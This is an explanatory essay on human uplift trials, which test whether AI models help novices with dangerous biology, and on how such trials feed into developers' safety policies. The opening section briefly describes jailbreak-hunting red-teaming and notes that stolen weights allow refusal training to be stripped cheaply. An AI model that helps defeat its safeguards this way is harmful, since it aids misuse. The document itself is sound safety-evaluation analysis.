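# Human red-team trials as a trigger for AI safety mitigations: cost, repeatability and design

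## What a human trial measures and how it could trigger safeguards

A human red-team trial, or uplift trial, tests whether an AI model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers recruit participants, set them a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one, give some of them the model, and see whether those people do better than the rest. Several AI companies have published safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model can substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. These safeguards include filters on dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who obtains the weights can run and alter the model. A human trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model can give that much help. It is also slow and expensive, and people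 who agree on the policies disagree about how much should depend on such trials.

AI developers use "red-teaming" for two different activities. In one, testers attack a model's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company had also met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. In the other activity, testers play the attacker to learn whether the model would be useful to a real one. A human trial is this second kind of red-teaming, and refusals mostly get in its way because they hide the model's knowledge.

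Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set separate tests for a model's capabilities and its safeguards. The need for stricter safeguards depended on the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove its refusal training for less than 1% of the original training cost. Testers would then check whether the safeguards were good enough by attacking the deployed product with refusals and misuse detection switched on.

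The same experiment can serve either purpose, depending on which version of the model the participants get. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) quotes the result of one that Anthropic ran on its Claude 3 models. Compared with a group that had only internet search, people who used the model without safeguards answered harmful biology questions slightly more accurately and in less time. Those who used it with safeguards showed no difference on either measure. A trial of the safeguarded version alone would have found no help, which is correct for the product but misses the help the model could give someone who stole its weights.

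### Uplift and the comparison group

Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. Suppose 200 people attempt a task, 100 with the model (the AI group) and 100 without it (the comparison group). If 15 people in the AI group succeed and 5 in the comparison group do, the uplift is 15% minus 5%, or 10 percentage points. As a ratio, it is 15% divided by 5%, or threefold.

The difference can be large when the ratio is small, and vice versa. A rise from 50% to 60% is also 10 points but only 1.2-fold, and a rise from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold but less than one point. The difference gives the number of extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts, which is ten per hundred for a 10-point rise. The ratio gives the factor by which the model multiplies the existing risk. Reporting only one of them can make the same result look alarming or trivial.

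Without the comparison group, the 15% would mean little, since 15% of people might manage the task with a search engine. So the comparison group gets everything the AI group gets (time, equipment, internet access, textbooks) except the model. Participants are assigned to the groups at random because, if they chose for themselves, the keener or more technical ones might pick the AI group and succeed more often for that reason. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so a gap too large for luck to explain is due to the model.

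Giving the comparison group "everything except the model" requires deciding which other tools to include. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured added risk relative to search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. The exclusion was meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which each developer excuses its own dangerous model by pointing to someone else's. If the comparison group could use a rival's chatbot, the trial would measure only the risk added beyond that chatbot, which would probably be smaller.

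People attempted stand-in tasks for weapons work before language models existed. In the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged physicists who had just received their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon with basic support and no access to classified information. The aim was to assess the risk of nuclear proliferation. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, cites the experiment as a precedent for testing whether AI could lift a second-tier weapons programme to the level of a top one. It had much of the design of a modern trial, since the participants were capable but lacked specialist experience, could consult only certain sources, and had to produce only a design. However, it could not have measured uplift because there was no second group with an extra source of help. It measured how far people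 could get from a given starting point, which is what the comparison group measures in today's trials.

### If-then commitments and limit evals

A trial result has no consequences until someone has promised to act on it. Karnofsky's two papers are about such promises, called if-then commitments. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X (the tripwire capability), the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or further development if they are not ready. Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

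His main example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he gives the person a rough profile of a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and says a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%. If a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. In the earlier example, the AI group's 15% is above the 10% threshold and the comparison group's 5% is below it, but applying the threshold this way depends heavily on the stand-in task being about as hard as the real thing.

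People with very different expectations can sign the same promise, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects to pay for little beyond the testing. Testing is therefore nearly all of the sceptic's expected cost, so an expensive test makes the promise harder to sell.

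OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows how a capability threshold can trigger safeguards. On August 7 the company said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra until the model met stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. Internal evaluations suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did reach that level and that stronger safeguards were therefore necessary. But that threshold describes finding and exploiting unknown security flaws "without a person guiding each step", so the natural test is of the model working alone, whereas human trials suit thresholds about how much a model helps people.

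In the second paper, Karnofsky proposed six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a nonexpert on a basic weapon, and helping a moderately resourced state programme develop far more damaging ones. Two concern cyber operations, one concerns persuasion, and one concerns automating AI research. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, because he thought smaller threats would not justify costly safeguards.

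He also wanted each tripwire to be concrete enough to guide a test. Company thresholds at the time used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", and two honest people could disagree about whether a model had met them. He proposed pairing each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest evaluation of the capability that someone could in principle run within a year or so and use for key decisions. For the nonexpert weapons tripwire, this is a demanding human trial in which the model has to walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as the real one. Some of his other limit evals also involve people. For state cyber operations, experts with the model would attempt difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part. For persuasion, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to either conventional campaigning or an AI-centred version, then compare how many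 in each group change their minds.

A model that does well on a limit eval might still lack the tripwire capability, because success under controlled conditions doesn't guarantee success in the world. Karnofsky concludes that the developer should nevertheless act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, since no practical test remains to show otherwise. The limit eval also helps developers choose cheaper tests. If a cheap test measures a skill that the limit eval requires, a model that fails the cheap test would very likely fail the limit eval too, so nobody needs to run the limit eval. Passing the cheap test doesn't show that the model would pass the limit eval. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions about a subject won't be a good adviser on it, but a model that answers them all may or may not be one. Cheap tests therefore provide less reassurance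 as models improve and begin to pass them.

### From the ideal experiment to a set of questions

Karnofsky ranks the possible tests for the weapons tripwire from most informative to most practical. In the most informative test, which nobody can run, determined and reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise would try to produce and release an actual weapon. They would have moderate time and money, basic equipment, public sources and the model, but no human adviser. The experiment would measure whether they succeed reasonably often and whether they outperform a similar group without the model. Both measures are needed because if the model takes success from nearly impossible to slightly less so, the ratio between the groups may be large while the tripwire is still far off. If both groups succeed half the time, the danger is serious but the model has not caused it.

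The next option is a laboratory approximation, in which participants work through tasks analogous to parts of the process, particularly the hardest parts, using a harmless proxy that presents similar difficulties. Experimenters may also shorten the work. They have to guess, at least partly, what these changes leave out. Someone who completes each part separately might not have been able to combine them, and someone who fails in a few weeks might have succeeded in six months. Even these reduced versions are fairly expensive and take significant calendar time, and Karnofsky noted in 2024 that they were not the main approach in use.

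A third kind of experiment replaces the AI with a human expert, who plays the part of a future model and advises the treatment group over a messaging service such as Slack. The control group gets no such help. The result doesn't measure any existing model, but it shows which steps defeat beginners, when advice is useful, and how much expert-level help adds, which gives a baseline for comparing later models. If beginners still fail with an expert on call, worries about an AI adviser of the same quality look weaker. Researchers can also turn the transcripts into many quick tests by putting a participant's question to a model (along with, say, a photograph of work that has gone wrong) and checking whether the answer resembles the expert's.

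Question tests are among the most practical to run, and they were the most common kind in 2024. Some involve only the model, which answers multiple-choice or open questions, while others involve people. The Claude 3 trial was a question test with a comparison group, and its participants built nothing. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, described a similar test in its hypothetical examples. It scored written answers from people using a search engine and GPT against those from people using only a search engine, once for biologists with doctorates and once for undergraduates with some coursework. The label "uplift trial" therefore covers everything from an assisted quiz to months in a laboratory, and a result from one of these is weak evidence about the other.

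Any of these tests can understate or overstate a model's ability. A model may look weak because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, so the Carnegie Endowment paper recommends involving people experienced in elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. A model may also score well because it has memorised similar tasks, so test designers try to keep their tasks and solutions off the public web.

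### The safety buffer

Since tests are easier than the real task and take time to run, a developer that waits for proof of the capability may find out too late. The usual solution is a safety buffer, which requires safeguards once tests suggest that the tripwire is near. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured the buffer in "effective compute", roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without improvements in technique. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

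The buffer and the testing interval together set the deadline for any trial. Let T be the effective compute at which the dangerous capability appears. With a sixfold buffer, the test gives a positive result at T/6. In the worst case, a model is just under T/6 when the company tests it, so it passes as safe. The next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute, when the model is just below 4T/6, or two thirds of T. That test is positive, and effective compute can still grow 1.5-fold before the model reaches T. Anthropic gave this margin as the reason training could safely continue during the evaluation. With a tenfold interval, the model could have exceeded T before the next test.

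A 1.5-fold margin in effective compute is ample for a quick automated test. But a human trial might take weeks or months, and unless the company pauses training, the participants have to finish before effective compute grows by another 50%.

The scheme also assumes that someone can tell where T/6 is. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say with confidence how large a buffer should be. In a human trial, the developer could create a buffer without a compute multiple by choosing an easier proxy task, or by acting at a lower success rate than the one it fears. Either method will produce false alarms, which the 2023 policy provided for. If the safeguards were not ready when an alarm occurred, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test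 had been too conservative. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests before continuing. For Claude 3, it deliberately set the bar low, so that a model over the bar would lead to expert discussion and a review of the transcripts.

### What counts as a training milestone

Calls to test "at each training milestone" have meant different things. Anthropic's 2023 policy required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It also required one every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It did not require a human trial each time. Anthropic could delay a harder test until an easier one had shown warning signs, and the policy said only that red-teaming of the deployed product "may involve" experiments with and without the model.

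OpenAI's first framework called for more frequent testing. The company would test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. If effective compute grew 64-fold, Anthropic's compute rule would call for three rounds of testing, while a rule of one round per doubling would call for six.

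In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, having found that the shorter interval led its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over improving their methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the six-month interval. Under the policy, a preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met that standard if it showed at least a fourfold gain in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the relevant fields, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. It then went through a comprehensive assessment, which the company ideally wanted to finish within about a month. If the company could not then show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it would treat the model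 as having crossed it. A month is little time to recruit participants and run a laboratory study from scratch, and an unfinished or inconclusive trial would not delay the safeguards unless other evidence showed that the model was far enough below the threshold.

Current rules rely less on compute. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the milestones are stages of use (research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that more is needed during training, and that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

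Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the company's earlier promise to pause if safeguards lagged. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with a policy that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Under such a policy, a human trial could be the deciding evidence, one piece of evidence among several, or not used at all.

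## The case for letting human trials decide

Safety policies mostly define their thresholds by what a person could do with a model. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, would cross the company's weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction. That depends partly on the person's ability to ask useful questions, notice bad answers and follow the good ones. A test of the model alone doesn't measure this ability, so whoever reads the score has to guess how it would affect the outcome. A human trial measures the person and the model together, which is the main reason to base decisions about mitigations on it.

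A model's score can overstate or understate how dangerous it is. A model may know everything required and still be of little use to a beginner who can't tell when it is mistaken. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, describes specialists and nonspecialists trying to plan attacks with its help. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while the others tended to carry them forward. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. A model with a middling score can also be more dangerous than the score suggests, because a user with decent judgement can pick the one workable idea out of five.

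### Most of the cheap tests no longer reassure

The cheap tests that Karnofsky recommends are reassuring only while models fail them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviews the published multiple-choice tests in biology and finds that most saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025.

Harder tests have stayed useful only a little longer. Experts averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio designed to be difficult for specialists. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that score by the time Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, and it also scored above 80% on two long virology tasks that it carried out alone. Anthropic wrote in that model's system card that the model saturates many of its most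 concrete and objectively scored evaluations, leaving methods that involve "more fundamental uncertainty". Models still mostly fail one older test, on getting past biosecurity screening, but Anthropic plans to retire it because the company doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would work.

Once every new model passes a test, the test can't distinguish a model that is slightly useful to an attacker from one that is very useful. Human trials have not reached that point. In Anthropic's 2026 trials, people using the best available model still fell well short of a complete plan, so a better model could still have produced better results.

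### Uplift as a core safety measure

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2026) generalize this argument in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They propose making uplift on harmful tasks, which they call "harmful capability uplift", a core measure of AI safety, reported as routinely as benchmark scores.

Proponents of human trials criticize each of the usual methods for a different reason. Question sets test the model in isolation, and scores on safety benchmarks often rise just because models are getting more capable. Human raters judge whether an output is harmful without trying to use it. Red-teamers usually stop once the model produces something harmful, so nobody learns whether they could have acted on it or whether a search engine would have helped them as much.

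Vaccaro and colleagues propose replacing these with experiments that have at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is an uplift ratio, U.

If people alone score zero and people with the model score above zero, U is infinite. The paper treats this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest scrutiny, because the model has made a harmful task possible for someone who could not do it before. A second ratio, S, divides the score of people with the model by the score of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. If people alone score 20, the model alone 50 and the two together 60, then U is 3 but S is only 1.2, and most of the threefold uplift comes from people passing on the model's output.

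They also want to reverse some habits of behavioural science, since missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. A developer that wants to call a model safe should have to show that the uplift lies within limits set beforehand. Reporting no significant difference would not be enough, because any trial can fail to find one if it is small enough.

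Even so, they do not ask for a trial at every training milestone. Large studies can take months, and they accept that repeating a full one too often could bring evaluation to a halt. They propose using a statistical model to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for cases where the prediction exceeds a set threshold. The final decision would still rest on the human trial, but developers would rarely have to run one.

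The scheme relies on data from past trials, and there are few. The paper's table lists nine public studies, six of which found no significant difference between the groups. Five of the nine are Anthropic's.

Another problem with the ratio is that readers will probably take "2×" to mean the same thing whether it describes marks on a written plan or the chance of success. Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio because it has no units, so it can be used to compare tasks that researchers score in different ways. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 shows how much doubling someone's marks can differ from doubling their chance of success.

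### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 is the clearest public case of a human trial contributing to a decision about safeguards. Anthropic asked groups of 8 to 10 people to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and gave them up to two days. The comparison group had basic internet resources. The AI groups also had either Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, without safeguards and with Anthropic's research tools switched on. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

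The comparison group averaged 25% (±13), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (±11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (±13). Uplift, the ratio of a model group's average score to the comparison group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The differences were 17 and 38 percentage points. Every participant in every group made at least one critical failure, so apparently nobody, with or without a model, produced a plan that could have worked as written.

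Under Anthropic's threat analysis, the risk was acceptable if uplift was 2.8 or less, and there was significant additional risk if uplift was 5 or more (or if "raw uplift" was at least 0.8, which presumably means 80 percentage points). Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", the level of risk that calls for its stricter safeguards. Anthropic did not reach the same conclusion about Sonnet 4, whose uplift was 1.70.

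Caution was reasonable here because an uplift of 2.8 would have needed an average of 70% in the Opus 4 group, only seven points more than the group scored, and the trial had too few people to distinguish those two results. Whether one reads the ±13 as a standard deviation or as a 95% margin of error, the plausible range for the ratio runs from under 2 to about 3.5 or higher. The scoring was also unstable. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1 from Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the same model's uplift was 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. A change of that size in the other direction would have put Opus 4 well over 2.8.

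No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper threshold of a fivefold uplift or 80 points in this trial. The comparison group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores from everyone in the AI group would have produced only a fourfold uplift, or 75 points. The trial could therefore only clear a model or leave the question open.

### What the trial decided

Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The standard added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, as well as classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons.

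The safeguards for Opus 4 were already in preparation when the trial results came in, so the trial did not trigger them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would have the stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed, and it expected to have to refine them.

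Anthropic said it activated the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company says it had still not determined whether the model required the standard, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. This is a much weaker finding than that the model has the dangerous capabilities, but readers who remember only that Anthropic tested Opus 4 and then added safeguards will probably remember the stronger one. Epoch AI asked at the time whether the company's evaluations supported the decision. They do under Anthropic's policy at the time, which put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, but they would not have supported a public claim that Opus 4 enables amateurs to obtain a weapon.

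Sonnet 4's release is better evidence of the trial's influence. Sonnet 4 came out on the same day as Opus 4 and went through the same trial, but shipped without the ASL-3 safeguards. Supporters of human trials want them to distinguish between models in this way, but other tests also distinguished between these two. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on the two long virology tasks, against Sonnet 4's 0.55 and 0.64, and Deloitte's biosecurity specialists reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process only for Opus 4. Anthropic also ran the Sonnet 4 trial on an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable, and called the results initial. Little in this decision seems to have depended on the human trial.

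### From a written plan to laboratory work

A written plan leaves out most of what makes developing a weapon difficult. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for the real task, which also requires materials, months of persistence, and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skills that people learn in the lab and struggle to put into words. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model could triple the quality of people's plans without much changing what they can make.

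Anthropic tried to test this in 2024 with a small pilot in a real laboratory, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. There was no evidence of uplift, but even the people without Claude did surprisingly well on all the tasks, which left little room for a model to improve their results. With only eight participants, the pilot could also have missed a large effect.

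Anthropic instead concluded from the pilot that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many experts think. That is possible, but the procedures were fairly basic, and beginners who can do them may still fail at harder laboratory work. The company said the pilot was not strong evidence for or against uplift, and it co-sponsored a larger study, the Active Site laboratory trial.

The pilot complicates the case for human trials because it shows that a trial with real people and real equipment can still produce no usable result. It also supports the case, because no automated test would have revealed that the comparison group succeeded. That success matters to anyone relying on tacit knowledge to keep amateurs out.

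### Human trials in 2026

Most public information about recent practice concerns Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial. The other six included OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had run an earlier trial with 100 participants, which found no significant result, and Meta had run two.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported two human trials for Claude Mythos Preview. They bear on two thresholds in Anthropic's current policy. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns helping more capable groups produce new and far worse ones.

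In the first trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic said beforehand that it would treat an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the AI group as notable.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
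|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a comparison group of six who had only the internet. They were still far from the benchmark, and the best of them had two critical failures. Participants with the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than those with Opus 4.5, possibly by chance or because the Opus 4.5 groups could spread their 16 hours over four days and the later groups over only three.

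The last row of the table is a problem for the argument from direct measurement. It shows the model-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for, and the model did about as well alone as it did with a trained biologist. There were only five runs, and the model had some extra tools in them. But on this task the trial detected no benefit from including a person, the part of the system that automated tests leave out. The argument for including people is therefore weaker for written tasks, where a model can produce the whole answer, than for laboratory work, where a person has to carry out the physical steps.

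Anthropic also applied its strong safeguards for CB-1 despite a trial result that seemed reassuring. People with far more training than the threshold describes had used the model and missed the benchmark by a wide margin. But the model had passed most of the relevant automated benchmarks, and the median expert red-teamer said it gave specific, actionable help that saved meaningful time, a rating Anthropic had defined as a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability. The company said it was hard to be confident either way.

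Human trial evidence counted for more on CB-2. In the second trial, ten biologists used the model to develop a catastrophic scenario, again for up to 16 hours. None produced a plan that graders judged heavily dependent on the model, credibly executable and clearly beyond what earlier models had allowed. Even one such plan would have been notable. Anthropic cited this result, together with the red-teamers' reports of poor strategic judgement, in concluding that the model had not crossed CB-2. The trial had no comparison group, so it measured what people could achieve with the model but not how much the model contributed.

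Both trials used an earlier version of the model, because human studies take longer than automated ones. Anthropic used automated tests to argue that this version was similar enough to the released one. Even where the human trials counted as evidence, their relevance to the released model depended on these cheaper tests.

By September Anthropic had moved further from controlled trials. It now says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Mythos 5.1 did push the frontier, but the human exercises in its system card had no group working without the model. In the main exercise, five PhD-level biologists each worked with an expert in using language models to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and graders could not reliably tell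 their work from the generalists'. This suggests that the model closes much of the gap between a generalist and a specialist, but five teams provide only weak evidence, and the generalists might have done well without the model. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the purpose of a comparison group is to avoid relying on such opinions.

The exercise for the next model, Mythos 5.2, was larger but had the same limitation. According to the November 2026 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic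 concluded that the model did not cross CB-2. thezvi agreed, but objected that it was unclear what higher number would have changed the answer. Until a developer commits to such a number in advance, as Anthropic did in April with 1.8 critical failures, a human trial can only inform the decision.

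## The case for trials on a fixed schedule instead of at every milestone

Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR, argues that rigorous trials will rarely finish in time to affect a decision about a particular release, so they should run on their own schedule. In February 2026 he proposed holding them perhaps twice a year, and more often later. Developers would still run cheap automated tests on every new model, and the trials would show how far to trust the scores.

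Righetti had just helped Active Site, a biology research group in Massachusetts, to run one. He is a senior author of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results. In the trial, 153 beginners worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks, some with language models and some with only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the core tasks. Four new frontier models came out during those eight weeks. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so a trial of this length would have missed the release date even if the laboratory and participants had been ready.

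Under Righetti's plan, each trial would use models that had already taken the automated tests. The organisers would compare what people achieved with what the scores had led them to expect, and developers would use that comparison to interpret later scores. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew how much a model with such a score would help a beginner in a laboratory. The trial suggested that it would help less than most experts had predicted. It also showed how well beginners do without AI, which people had disagreed about, so a later finding of 15 percentage points of uplift would be easier to interpret.

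Using trials to check the tests is more modest than basing decisions about mitigations directly on their results. Righetti calls trial results perhaps "first among equals" and doesn't want anyone to rely on them alone. A trial that checks the tests also doesn't have to use the exact model awaiting release, which was a difficulty for Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview. But the plan assumes that the relation between test scores and human results holds from one trial to the next.

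When six months is too long to wait, Righetti suggests a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting and observing new participants as new models came out. The staff and laboratory would stay in use, and some result would always be pending. But each model would get few participants. If the laboratory recruited 306 people a year, about six a week, a model that stayed the newest for eight weeks would get 47 of them, and only half of those would use it. A newer model might also arrive before they finished. If they switched to it, the result couldn't be attributed to any one model, but keeping them on the old one would give a clean result about an outdated model. Each intake would also need its own comparison group, because the internet changes too.

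### Which releases can wait for a trial

Releasing a model first and running the trial later makes sense only if the developer can act on a bad result. Righetti therefore limits his proposal to release decisions that can be reversed to a meaningful degree. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, people can use the model only through the company, so it can tighten the filters or restrict access for everyone at once when a trial finds more uplift than expected. It will have run a higher risk for a few months, which Righetti thinks may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

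If a trial starts every 26 weeks and takes eight, the wait from a model's release to the end of its trial is 34 weeks for a model that just misses a start, and 21 weeks on average for a model released at a random time. Analysis adds to the wait. Active Site's participants did their work in the summer of 2025, and the paper by Hong and colleagues is dated February 18, 2026. A developer would probably see preliminary figures much sooner than that, but it could still sell a model for most of a year before learning how much it helped people in a laboratory. Righetti accepts that his proposal doesn't work when the gap is too long or the stakes in the meantime are intolerably high.

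A fixed schedule also doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't recall the copies or add filters to them, so if a trial found a large uplift after release, the developer could no longer reduce the danger. Such a model has to be tested before release, however long the trial takes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly reflects this, since releasing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment, in which testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker could.

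Open models are too capable to treat as a minor exception. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that developers had made only limited progress in defending them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the gap in ability between open and closed models had narrowed considerably.

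Even a closed release is only partly reversible. Stricter filters can't undo advice that someone has already received, and a thief who copies the weights before the trial keeps them. So the developer needs good security from the day of release, whatever the trial schedule.

### Money, staff and time

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti calls this comparable to leading biology benchmarks. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research. Testers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but he points out that most benchmarks now lose much of their value within months, once models beat them. If developers had to replace a benchmark twice a year, the replacements would cost $0.8 million at the Virology Capabilities Test's price or $5.8 million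 at LAB-Bench's, compared with $3.8 million for two trials.

SecureBio, which designed the Virology Capabilities Test, sees a much larger difference in cost between benchmarks and trials. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the cost of an uplift study with good statistical power at millions. Running the benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what it cost to develop, though this can still be significant if the model does a lot of reasoning. SecureBio also thinks a benchmark can remain informative after models have beaten it. The cost of LAB-Bench is far outside SecureBio's range for benchmarks, so Righetti's comparison depends heavily on whether LAB-Bench is typical. His more important point, that a frontier developer can afford a trial, holds with either set of figures.

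Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to get than money. Four people dedicated themselves to the Active Site trial for over a year. Before the eight weeks could begin, they had to design and test the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants. He particularly stresses operations staff, who keep such a project running day to day. A developer that decides in March to run a trial in April can't hire a team like this in time, but a regular schedule would give one steady work. Righetti's post also advertises Active Site's vacancies, so he has a reason to emphasise the shortage. Still, the trial took more than a year of work to produce eight weeks of data, which suggests he is right.

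Some of this work gets easier each time, because the next team can reuse tasks, written procedures, scoring schemes and much of the ethics application. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its method as repeatable, and an earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), includes lessons on designing and running such studies. Righetti thinks later trials could take less time without losing rigour.

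Other costs will hardly fall. Repeating an eight-week task still takes eight weeks and requires the same bench space, materials and supervision. Each trial also needs new recruits, because people who have finished one are no longer beginners. The recruits have to learn to use models that didn't exist at the last trial, and someone has to go through hundreds of pages to find where the models gave bad advice. Studying a different threat can mean starting almost from scratch. Righetti expects trials of whether AI helps teams of experts with new weapons designs to be substantially harder, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. He wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

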